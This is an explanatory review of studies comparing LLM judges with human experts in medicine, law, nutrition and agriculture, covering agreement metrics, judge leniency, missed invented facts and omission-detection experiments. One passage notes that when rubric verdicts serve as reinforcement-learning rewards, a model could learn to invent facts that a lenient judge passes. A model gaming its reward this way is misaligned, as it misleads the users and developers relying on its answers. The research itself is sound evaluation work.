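# Why LLM judges disagree with human experts: missed factual errors, missing context and forced choices

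## What an LLM judge does and how its agreement with experts is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another language model in place of a person. Developers use LLM judges because they are faster and cheaper than experts. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, experts took more than an hour on average to make each comparison of finished work. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) spent an estimated 200 person-hours labelling programming feedback from five models for *Beyond Consensus*. But in specialist fields such as medicine, law and agriculture, a judge's grades often differ from those of a domain expert, a person qualified in the field of the answer.

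### What goes in and what comes out

In pointwise grading, the simplest format, the judge gives a score or a pass/fail verdict to one answer on its own. The prompt contains the question and the answer. In the template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge must reason step by step before giving a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The template includes no information about what a correct answer would be, so the grade depends on what the model learned in training.

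Developers can give the judge the source text that the answer should follow, or a reference answer, which they take as correct, for comparison. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, supplied the accepted answers to trivia questions and had each judge reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Developers may also write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and ask the judge for a verdict on each one.

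*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of professional tasks, most of which end in a file such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The rubrics average 71 criteria per task. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, receives the task prompt, the rubric and the finished work. It can view pages and run code on the files, and for every criterion it returns a pass or fail, a justification and the files it relied on. It does not receive the drawings, scans and tables from which the work started, but it can grade without them because the professionals who wrote the rubrics stated the expected value or property in each criterion.

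In a pairwise comparison, the judge gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines this as a function that takes an instruction *i* and two responses, *r_m* and *r_n*, and returns *m* or *n*. The function can't return a tie or "neither", and the winning answer can still be wrong. The order of the answers can also affect the choice. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave judges each pair in both orders, so the first and second positions should each get half the wins. For Claude Opus 4.6, the imbalance was under one percentage point. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, gave one position about 69% of the wins, with almost perfect consistency from run to run.

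Pairwise verdicts are central to collecting preferences for training, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while pointwise scores matter when the absolute level of quality is important, as in feedback to students. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rubric verdicts also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to produce whatever scores well. If the judge passes invented facts, the model could learn to invent more of them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that measured pass rates also directly inform decisions about whether to release a model.

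### A spraying recommendation with three faults

Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot in October how to control weeds in winter wheat. The chatbot recommends spraying a weedkiller, Tarlovex 200, this week, because the weeds are about to grow fast and will absorb more of it. A developer wants the answer graded on three pass/fail criteria. The product must exist and be approved for wheat, the timing must suit the season, and the crop must be old enough to be sprayed without damage.

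Tarlovex 200 does not exist. An agronomist would search the register of approved products, find nothing and mark the answer as failing the first criterion. An LLM judge without access to the register may well mark it as passing, since the name looks like any other product name. Tarlovex 200 is a false entity, the term for something an answer names that does not exist or is the wrong one.

The advice on timing is sound in spring, when weeds start to grow fast, but wrong in October, when growth is slowing down. The agronomist knows when the farmer asked. If the judge's prompt contains only the question and the answer, the judge is missing the context that decides this criterion, namely the date.

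The answer also leaves out the wheat's growth stage. A spray that older plants tolerate can harm seedlings with only a leaf or two, and in October a field could be at either stage, depending on when the farmer sowed it. The agronomist would write "unsure" when asked whether the crop is old enough. A judge that can return only pass or fail faces a forced choice, and neither verdict will match the agronomist's.

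Each criterion needs a different fix. The judge needs a product register for the first and a date for the second. No reference work can settle the third, so somebody has to ask the farmer or the format has to allow "unsure" as an answer.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to compute but can be misleading when most answers are good. Suppose experts pass 90 of 100 answers, and the judge passes those 90 plus 8 of the 10 that the experts failed. Their agreement is 92%, even though the judge missed 8 of the 10 bad answers.

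| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Experts fail | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 98 | 2 | 100 |

The judge and the experts agree on 92 of 100 answers, so percent agreement is 92%. But the judge passes 8 of the 10 answers that the experts rated as bad. A judge that passed every answer would still reach 90% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them says "pass":

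κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.92, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Experts pass 90% of answers and the judge passes 98%, so by chance both would pass an answer with probability 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882, and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002. That makes p_e 0.884, and kappa is 0.036 / 0.116, or about 0.31, on a scale where perfect agreement gives 1 and the judge that passes everything gets 0.

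Real judges have come close to this pattern. Jain and colleagues used 14 language models to judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those two rates would agree with the human experts about 91% of the time. The newest of these models date from 2025 and the rates may well have improved since, but a judge can still reach high agreement while accepting most invalid feedback if little of the feedback is invalid.

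The damage becomes visible when someone uses such a judge to compare models. Collot and colleagues give the formula. If the true share of good answers is x, the judge reports a pass rate of

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

where TPR is the share of good answers that it passes and FPR the share of bad ones that it passes. For the judge in the table these are 1 and 0.8. A model with 90% good answers gets a pass rate of 98%, and a model with 70% gets 94%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 4. The shrinkage factor, TPR minus FPR, is called Youden's J. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by it, or by the equivalent balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good answers passed and the share of bad answers failed. The judge in the table has a balanced accuracy of 60%.

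Kappa can also mislead when one verdict dominates. In *AdversaBench* (2026), two judges agreed on 87% of 45 test cases but had a kappa of −0.05, because both failed nearly everything and chance alone would have produced 87% agreement. A low kappa on such a set may mean that the judge is poor, or only that the set has too few passing answers to tell. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and reports, among other measures, PABAK, a variant that adjusts for lopsided verdicts. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the agreement rate minus one, which would give the judge in the table a high score of 0.84 even though it passes four out of five bad answers. Separate counts for good and bad answers are harder to misread than any of these coefficients.

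A given percentage agreement also does not correspond to a fixed kappa. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human labels on 95.6% of one benchmark, RewardBench, with a kappa of 0.90, and on 84.9% of another, MT-Bench, with a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement, their explanation for the gap on MT-Bench, can account for only part of it, because 84.9% agreement on three equally likely verdicts (A, B or tie) would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their percentage excludes the pairs that humans called ties, and disagreement over ties probably accounts for much of the rest of the gap.

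### Experts as the yardstick

A judge's agreement with experts is usually compared with how often the experts agree with one another on the same items. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 71%. Singh and colleagues found 96.2% agreement between judge and experts (kappa 0.91) and 99.8% among experts. The two judges therefore fall short of expert agreement by similar amounts, about 5 and 4 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports agreement rates from 66% to 96% across 13 healthcare studies, with a median of 83%. It is impossible to tell whether 83% is good without knowing how often the experts in those studies agreed with one another.

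Experts sometimes differ so much that any one expert's grade is a poor target for an LLM judge. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from the Thai bar exam to which three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points. The first marked it down for omitting the decisive provision of the law. The second thought the provision was implicit in the reasoning. Three LLM judges scored the answer between 5.5 and 6, close to the examiners' average of 5.3.

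*SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, shows something similar on a larger scale. Three graders with a tax law background fully agreed on only 3 of 20 statements, while the automated grader's scores tracked the average human score well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The paper counts this in favour of automated grading. The correlation is decent evidence that the judge follows the middle of expert opinion, but averaging removes the graders' dispute over the right grade. If each grader had good grounds, there may be no single correct grade. Theorists handle that case by recording a response set, which is all the ratings a rater considers reasonable for one item.

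Agreement also depends on who the human raters are. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 datasets with human ratings. On graded scales, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. They suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features while experts apply stricter criteria from their field, though they call this speculative. They also warn that a judge and its human raters may agree because they share a bias. High agreement with crowd workers is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge medical or farming advice well. Even statistical tests of whether a model can replace human raters depend on the quality of the raters used for comparison.

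### Lenient and strict judges

A lenient judge grades higher than the experts and a strict one grades lower, but percent agreement does not show which kind a judge is. In the worked case, a judge that fails all 10 bad answers and 8 good ones also agrees with the experts 92% of the time. Its kappa is higher, at 0.67, but kappa does not show the direction of the disagreement either, because swapping the two raters leaves the result unchanged. If the answers are advice on spraying, the lenient judge lets eight bad recommendations reach farmers, while the strict judge blocks eight good ones.

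In most of the reported errors, LLM judges are more lenient than experts. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) found that LLM judges scored merchant risk assessments on average 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o scored legal exam papers uniformly higher than the Polish examining committee did. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the automated judge was on average 6.4 points more lenient than human graders, even though 40% of human and automated scores were within ten points of each other, close to the 46.7% for pairs of human graders. One exception is *SecRespond* (2026), a test of AI agents that respond to security breaches, in which the judges were slightly stricter than a human security expert and agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa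 of 0.94.

For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation, which shows whether two raters put answers in a similar order but ignores any constant offset between them. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with the human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the most lenient and the strictest judge differed by 219 points on the same essays. On a set of English essays, the spread among judges was 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained humans differed by about 1%. Averaging repeated runs of a judge made its scores more stable but did not change its bias.

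### Matching verdicts with different reasons

The table would count an agronomist and an LLM judge as agreeing even if the agronomist failed the Tarlovex answer because the product does not exist and the judge failed it for not mentioning protective gloves.

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the omissions named by an LLM judge and a clinician in 8,725 cases where both had found a medical chatbot's answer incomplete. The reasons matched fully in 24.6% of cases, partly in 45.2% and not at all in 30.2%. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge named missing advice on when to stop and on conditions such as preeclampsia. Revising the answer on the judge's advice would have left the clinician's concern unaddressed. The percentages are approximate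 because another language model sorted the reasons, guided by a small set of hand-labelled examples, but the mismatch in reasons is too large for sorting errors to explain.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests judges on answers that cite technical standards, some of which newer standards have replaced. A judge gets credit for catching an outdated citation only if its stated reason is that the standard has been replaced. Without that rule, a judge that objected to every old document would get a perfect score on the faulty answers.

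Researchers use several kinds of study to learn why judges and experts disagree. Side-by-side comparisons, in which both grade the same answers, show where they disagree and which grader is more lenient, but a real answer often has several faults at once, so the cause of the disagreement remains unclear. Experiments isolate causes by changing one thing at a time. Shah and colleagues, for example, keep the answer fixed and change only the date in the question, so that the same citation goes from wrong to right. Theoretical work explains how to interpret an agreement figure when more than one grade is reasonable. Trials test fixes, for instance by giving the judge a product register or an "unsure" option and counting how many bad answers still pass.

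## Side-by-side comparisons in medicine, nutrition and law

Researchers have compared LLM judges with experts on nutrition and mental health advice, medical questions and legal questions, and in several studies they examined why the two disagreed. LLM judges pass answers with errors that experts notice, and judges given a reference answer also fail correct answers that differ from it.

### Dietitians and psychologists compared with GPT-4

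Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 prompts about nutrition and 25 about mental health, and collected an answer to each from GPT-4o and from the weaker GPT-3.5. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists picked the better answer to every prompt in their own field and explained each choice. GPT-4, a 2023 model, did the same task as the LLM judge.

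GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on 64% of the prompts and with the psychologists on 60%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Nobody could declare a tie, so some of the disagreement among experts may come from pairs of responses that were about equally good.

The experts' explanations show that they looked first for wrong or harmful advice. One dietitian objected that an answer to a person with diabetes should have warned of the dangers of a ketogenic diet. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked faults like these. Its explanations mostly repeated details from the answers, while the experts brought in facts that were in neither answer.

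The experts and GPT-4 also judged clarity differently. The experts wanted short, plain answers that a client could follow. One psychologist liked a brief answer because a longer one could worry a reader who might have obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4 tended to rate the more detailed answer as clearer. They agreed on some points, such as preferring answers that referred the user to a professional.

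GPT-4's explanations are weaker evidence than the experts'. The software read GPT-4's preference from the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers, then prompted it for two or three sentences of justification, so the justification may not describe what produced the preference. If the justification doesn't mention a harmful recommendation, GPT-4 may have failed to detect the problem, or may have detected it and given it little weight.

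Szymanski and colleagues also told the LLM judge to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist, but the experiment was too small to tell whether this persona had any effect. Agreement rose to 68% in nutrition and 64% in mental health. The paper's abstract reports these figures, and the paper concludes that personas can improve agreement. With 25 prompts per field, however, each rise came from a single prompt, as matches went from 16 to 17 in nutrition and from 15 to 16 in mental health. On questions about specific qualities of the answers, the persona raised agreement in some categories and lowered it in others. The largest change was a drop in agreement with the psychologists about clarity, from 70% to 40%, a difference of only about three questions out of ten.

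They then gave the same prompts to ten lay people per field, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 80% of the prompts in both fields. One possible reason is that developers train models mostly on the preferences of lay people. The result fits what Bavaresco and colleagues found on graded scales, where models also matched non-experts better than experts. On its own it is weak evidence, because chance could easily produce the gap between 20 matches out of 25 with lay people and 16 with experts. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, but this seems to treat all 250 choices as independent, even though the ten people rated the same 25 prompts.

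### Recognising incomplete medical answers

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can tell incomplete medical answers from complete ones. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM 70B, a version of Llama with extra biomedical training. In MedExpert, one of the study's two datasets, clinicians had listed the omissions in 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. They had also rated how much harm each omission could do. An answer counted as incomplete if it had an omission rated worse than "mild", and 34% of the answers did.

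The main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen incomplete answer a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one, counting ties as half. A judge that always scores incomplete answers worse than complete ones has an AUC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5. AUC does not depend on the pass mark, so a judge cannot raise it just by being stricter with every answer.

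On MedExpert, the judges' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, close to guessing. On the other dataset, 1,281 conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, the best judge reached 0.66. OpenBioLLM's biomedical training did not help.

A judge that flags nearly every answer can look useful despite a low AUC, because it catches most of the incomplete ones. With a five-point scale, GPT-5 Mini flagged about nine in ten of the answers in MedExpert, including 93% of the incomplete ones. Only 35% of the flagged answers were incomplete, compared with 34% of the whole dataset, so a clinician who read only the flagged answers would find omissions at almost the same rate as one who picked answers at random. Across the judges, clinicians would have to read at least 90% of the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

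DeLucia and colleagues then used few-shot prompting, adding example answers that clinicians had already rated to the prompt. On HealthBench with a three-point scale, Llama went from catching 4% of the incomplete answers to catching 47%. Most of the improvement across the judges came from flagging more answers of every kind. DeLucia and colleagues describe AUC as flat, which is roughly right, although it rose from 0.53 to 0.63 in the Llama case and fell in others. No judge with examples beat the 0.66 that GPT-5 Mini had reached without them. The new prompts also told the judge to search for missing information and to reason in four steps, so the examples may not account for all of the gains or losses.

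The examples also changed the type of mistake judges made. Without examples, judges showed no sign of detecting the omission in 77% of the incomplete answers they passed on the three-point scale. With examples, that share fell to 50%, while the share in which judges detected the omission but treated it as minor rose by 27 points. The judges got better at finding gaps but not much better at deciding which ones mattered. The false alarms also suggest this, since in 50 to 81% of them, depending on the rubric, the judge had flagged something the clinician considered inessential.

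The MedExpert results are better evidence than the HealthBench results. For HealthBench, clinicians wrote the criteria for each answer, but GPT-4.1 decided whether the answer met them, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be GPT-4.1's. Neither dataset includes a comparison with how often two clinicians would agree about omissions, so part of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between clinicians. The three judges were also much weaker than the strongest models available in 2026.

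### Large differences between clinical tasks

Stronger judges match physicians on some tasks and fall far short on others. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers written by clinicians and AI models. Eight LLM judges scored the answers on five clinical tasks, using the rubrics from the original studies. A judge's score counted as agreeing with the physicians' score if the two were within one point on a 0-to-5 scale, or within 10% of the maximum on other scales.

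The table gives the agreement for the three strongest judges, with weighted kappa in brackets. Weighted kappa is a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in score more than small ones.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of emergency patients | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) | 87% (0.72) | 88% (0.66) |
| Quality of consultation notes | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) | 75% (0.58) | 77% (0.83) |
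| Diagnosis of difficult published cases | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) |
| Decisions about treatment and tests | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) | 71% (0.86) | 95% (0.90) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) | 67% (0.92) |

No judge reached the physicians' percentage on every task. The widest gap is on the 19-point rubric, which gives points for each plausible diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the next steps. On average, the physicians awarded 74% of the available points, GPT-5 59% and Claude 57%. Scoring 15 or 17 percentage points lower can by itself push many scores outside the 10% margin, even if the judge ranks the answers sensibly. The kappas of Claude and GPT-5 on this task suggest that their rankings were only partly sensible.

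Claude was strict here and on the difficult published cases, but slightly lenient on the emergency patients, where it gave 82% of the points on average and the physicians gave 78%. A judge's leniency can therefore vary by task, so a developer cannot measure it on one task and use the result to correct scores on another.

The comparison also slightly favors the judges. Buckley and colleagues compared each judge with the physicians' agreed score or, if there was none, their average, but they compared each physician with individual colleagues. An agreed or averaged score contains less individual error and is easier to match, so Claude's 91% on emergency patients does not mean that it grades better than a physician. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini equals the physicians in percentage agreement but has a lower kappa (0.80 versus 0.92).

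Some of the gap seems to come more from local scoring habits than from medical knowledge. Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. On the 19-point rubric, training on 93 scored answers from two cases raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%, about twice that of Claude and GPT-5. The model could learn from two cases how generously a panel awards points, but not much medicine. Putting five scored examples in the prompt had mixed results, improving agreement on some tasks but lowering it on consultation notes from 76% to 67%.

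A judge trained this way may also copy the panel's leniency. In one case, the correct diagnosis was a fistula between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. GPT-5, which had seen only the first few words of the case, suggested three explanations for the patient's racing heart, none of which was the fistula. The trained judge gave the answer full marks. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment and suggest it may reflect the leniency of the physician whose grades the judge learned from.

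The study compares scores but does not examine individual disagreements, so it cannot show whether Claude deducted points because it overlooked something good in the answers or because it required more before giving a point.

### Errors outside the reference answer

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write their own answers. Six medical experts graded the answers of four models as correct or incorrect. Both the experts and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had the official answers. A physician read the cases where the judge and the experts disagreed.

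The kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.649 on 743 valid items. Among the experts it was 0.921, but Lasik and colleagues calculated that figure from just 15 questions that all six had graded, after removing one expert whose grades did not fit the others'. The true gap between judge and experts is probably smaller than the difference between the two kappas.

The experts passed 220 of the 743 answers and the judge passed 270. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that the two agreed on about 84% of the answers. The judge passed roughly 83 answers that the experts had failed and failed roughly 33 that they had passed. It disagreed with the experts on about 15% of the answers in each group, and it looks lenient overall because the experts had failed most of the answers.

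A senior physician read 74 cases in which seven other LLM judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, all gave the same verdict and one expert disagreed. The physician set aside three cases because the official answer was out of date and sorted the other 71 by features that might explain the disagreement.

In 14 of the 71 cases, the answer contained a medical term that does not exist, such as a hybrid of Polish and Latin. The experts failed 12 of these answers, which means that all seven judges had passed them. Fourteen answers, some of them also in the first group, had an error in material the question had not asked for, and the experts failed all 14. The judges tended to accept an answer once it contained the expected content, whatever else was in it. They also tended to accept misspelt medical terms, which appeared in ten answers, nine of which the experts failed.

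Some of these faults are more serious than others. A misspelt term may do no harm if the reader can tell what it should be, and the experts may be strict about it partly out of professional habit. An invented term is more worrying because it suggests that the rest of the answer may be unreliable too.

The cases also don't show how often judges miss invented terms. The physician read only disagreements, so an answer with an invented term that both sides failed would not be among them. The 12 answers do show that seven judges, some of them strong, can all pass the same invented term, and adding more judges would not have helped in these cases.

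The same problem appeared on a larger scale in law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three language models in the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a ruling. The official examining committee graded the three rulings, and GPT-4o graded them too, using criteria from the committee's documents.

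| Model that wrote the ruling | Committee, total of 100 | GPT-4o, total of 100 | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three rulings and GPT-4o would have passed them all. The committee found citations of nonexistent articles, including an Article 514(4) of the procurement law, and real articles applied to the wrong point. It also found that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that was not in the case. Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, produced something closer to an outline than a ruling, but GPT-4o scored it only five points below the best.

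The committee's and GPT-4o's scores were much closer on language and style, which was worth ten points. The committee gave the rulings 7, 7 and 3, and GPT-4o gave each an 8. Committee members said the rulings had looked convincing to them too, until they read more carefully.

GPT-4o had a list of the correct findings in the case but not the text of the law, so it could not look up whether a cited article existed. This can explain why it missed invented articles, but not the whole difference. The list included the correct division of costs between the parties, yet GPT-4o gave at least 85 points to each of the three rulings, all of which got the costs wrong according to the committee. GPT-4o probably did not check the rulings carefully against the list.

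The test covered three rulings and one judge from 2024, and the committee knew that AI had written the texts. This may have lowered its marks, but it seems unlikely to account for gaps of 51 to 77 points. The paper gives one mark per criterion for the whole committee, so readers can't tell how much the examiners disagreed with each other.

### Correct answers that differ from the reference

A reference answer can also make a judge too strict. In 20 of the 71 Polish medical cases, the model's answer fitted a reasonable reading of the question, but not the one behind the official answer. The experts accepted 19 of the 20, while the judges usually failed such answers because they did not match the official one. The ambiguity came mostly from removing the multiple-choice options. Three of the questions, for example, had asked which of several statements was false. Without those statements, the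 models reasonably wrote false ones of their own.

It is hard to say how common this is, because 13 of the 20 cases came from the expert whom Lasik and colleagues had excluded for grading differently from the others. But the remaining experts accepted all seven answers of this type that they graded.

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found that an LLM judge was strict overall when grading answers about South Korean fire-safety law. The questions came from people who had written to the National Fire Agency, and the agency's replies served as reference answers. GPT-4o both answered the questions and judged the answers. Two of the paper's authors graded the same answers. They are not lawyers, but they could consult the agency's replies and the relevant laws, and their kappa with each other was 0.88.

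The judge agreed with the human raters on 88.3% of the answers, a kappa of about 0.74. It failed 15% of the answers that the raters accepted (10.8% of all answers) and passed 3% of those they rejected (0.9% of all answers). GPT-4o was therefore stricter than the human raters, even though it was judging its own answers.

Chae and colleagues attribute most of the judge's wrong failures to short official replies. They argue that the judge treats the reply as a complete reference answer and marks down more specific answers. In their example, someone asked whether parts of an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp probably falls under an exemption for places such as barns, where outside air flows through, and advised checking with the local fire station. GPT-4o's answer listed all eight exemptions in the technical standard. The judge failed it,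 although the human raters passed it.

The example is less clear than the explanation suggests. The list includes the right exemption, but also bathrooms and places with corrosive gas, and the answer does not specify which item applies to the ramp. A fire-safety lawyer might well have agreed with the judge. The judge's reason is unknown because the prompt allowed only a 1 or a 0 as output.

The study also includes an example of the opposite error. The question was when a military base should carry out its first fire inspection if nobody knows when the building was approved for use. The agency told the base to ask the Ministry of National Defense for the date, while GPT-4o recommended asking the fire authorities. The judge passed GPT-4o's answer, but the human raters failed it because it did not name the ministry.

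The paper gives two contradictory explanations of this case. According to one passage, the judge overlooked a necessary detail. According to another, the advice to ask the fire authorities was just as good, and the judge made too much of the missing name. The second explanation cannot be right, because the judge passed the answer despite the missing name. If only the ministry has the approval date, the answer sends the base to the wrong office and the human raters were right to fail it.

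Many of the LLM judges' errors in the Polish and Korean studies could arise because the judges mainly check whether an answer contains what the reference answer contains. A judge that works this way will miss mistakes in any additional content and fail correct answers that differ from the reference. An expert uses the reference as a guide and checks the rest from personal knowledge.

### Limits of reading disagreements

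Most of these samples are small. With 25 prompts, an observed agreement of 64% is compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 80%, which includes the 75% rate at which the dietitians agreed with one another. The nutrition study alone therefore does not establish that GPT-4 agrees with dietitians less often than they agree with each other. Larger studies such as GRAND-ROUNDS provide stronger evidence of a gap but less evidence about its causes.

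The researchers also worked out most of the reasons for the disagreements afterwards. The Polish physician defined the categories after reading the cases, then sorted the same cases into them, knowing how the experts had graded and what they had written. A second physician might have defined other categories or sorted some answers differently. DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to sort far more disagreements, over 12,000, but a language model may miss some of the same things as the judges it is assessing.

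Some cases also mix several causes. The rulings in the Polish exam cited invented articles, misapplied articles and got costs wrong, so we can't tell from GPT-4o's high marks whether it would have noticed an invented article in an otherwise sound ruling. Testing this would require two copies of a ruling that differ only in the invented article.

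## Experiments with known errors and omissions

Researchers can take an answer that they have good reason to think is sound and make a copy with a single flaw, either by changing one fact, name or number or by deleting one item the answer needs. The judge then grades both versions. Because the versions differ only in that flaw, a consistent difference between the grades must come from it. If the grade doesn't change, the judge has failed to penalize the flaw.

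### One change and an unaltered twin

Suppose the spraying recommendation originally named an approved weedkiller, and a judge gave it 9 out of 10. The researcher replaces the weedkiller with the nonexistent Tarlovex 200 and asks for a new grade. If the score falls to 8 and the pass mark is 7, the judge has reacted to the change, but not enough to fail the answer. If the score stays at 9, the judge may have missed the false product, or it may have detected it and given it no weight. The judge's written reasons can help to show which, as can asking it directly whether the product exists. An ordinary answer can't be analysed this way, because nobody knows what score it would have got without the error.

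Researchers also need the unaltered version to count false alarms. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 language models 100 bibliographic references to check, 50 valid and 50 invalid, with online search switched on. One model, ERNIE, identified all 50 invalid references, so it would have scored 100% on a test with only invalid ones. But it also rejected 88% of the valid references, which reduced its accuracy to 56%. That was still the best of the 13 models, whose average was 38%, worse than guessing.

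Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this into a pair of measures. Write J(x) for the judge's verdict on a text x, and J(Tx) for its verdict after an edit T. Then

S = probability that J(x) = J(Tx), for edits that should not change the verdict

R = probability that J(x) ≠ J(Tx), for edits that should change it

A judge that always returns the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless. Neither score can be inferred from the other, so R can't be interpreted without S. Most tests of judge bias measure only S, for instance by reformatting an answer and checking that its grade doesn't change.

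*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) was an early paper that used deliberate faults to test judges. It looked for kinds of fault that evaluator models fail to penalise. The experiments from 2026 add more careful controls and, in some cases, evidence about causes.

### Omissions in clinical notes

The most thorough of these experiments concerns AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from a conversation between doctor and patient. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in three published audits of such notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges can find such omissions. In concurrent, independent work, DeLucia and colleagues found that judges performed close to chance on incomplete medical answers, but they did not compare omissions with added or altered statements.

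Fox and colleagues define an omission as information that was established in the consultation but is missing from the note. This is stricter than clinical practice, because a good short note can leave things out. They could not use doctors' own notes as the correct version, because all 98 that they compared with the transcripts had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Instead, they had a language model list the facts in each transcript, had other models check the list, repaired the note until it matched the list, and then deleted one fact from the note.

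Deletion was hard because clinical notes often repeat information. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by a panel of models. Most of the rest failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Fox and colleagues therefore sorted the omissions by what was left. Of the 293 notes with omissions used for evaluation, 150 had no trace of the fact, 86 kept a fragment of it, and 57 still stated it in full elsewhere. For comparison, another 202 notes contained one added or altered statement, and 112 were clean.

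The eight versions of the judge all ran on the same GPT-family model without extended reasoning. They differed in whether the prompt asked only if the transcript supported the note or also if anything important was missing, whether the answer was yes/no or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the judge answered once or eight times. The first measure was how often a judge scored the faulty note below the correct version, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would give 0.50. The eight versions reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

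In practice, a judge is given one note, with no paired note to compare it with. The table shows how often five judges flagged single notes. The last two rows show redesigned judges.

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, asked only about support, one answer | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Yes/no, asked about support and completeness, eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% |
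| Score, asked about support and completeness, eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact on a list | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists the facts first, with extended reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The second row would look like a partial success without the clean notes. With them, it is mostly a judge that complains a lot.

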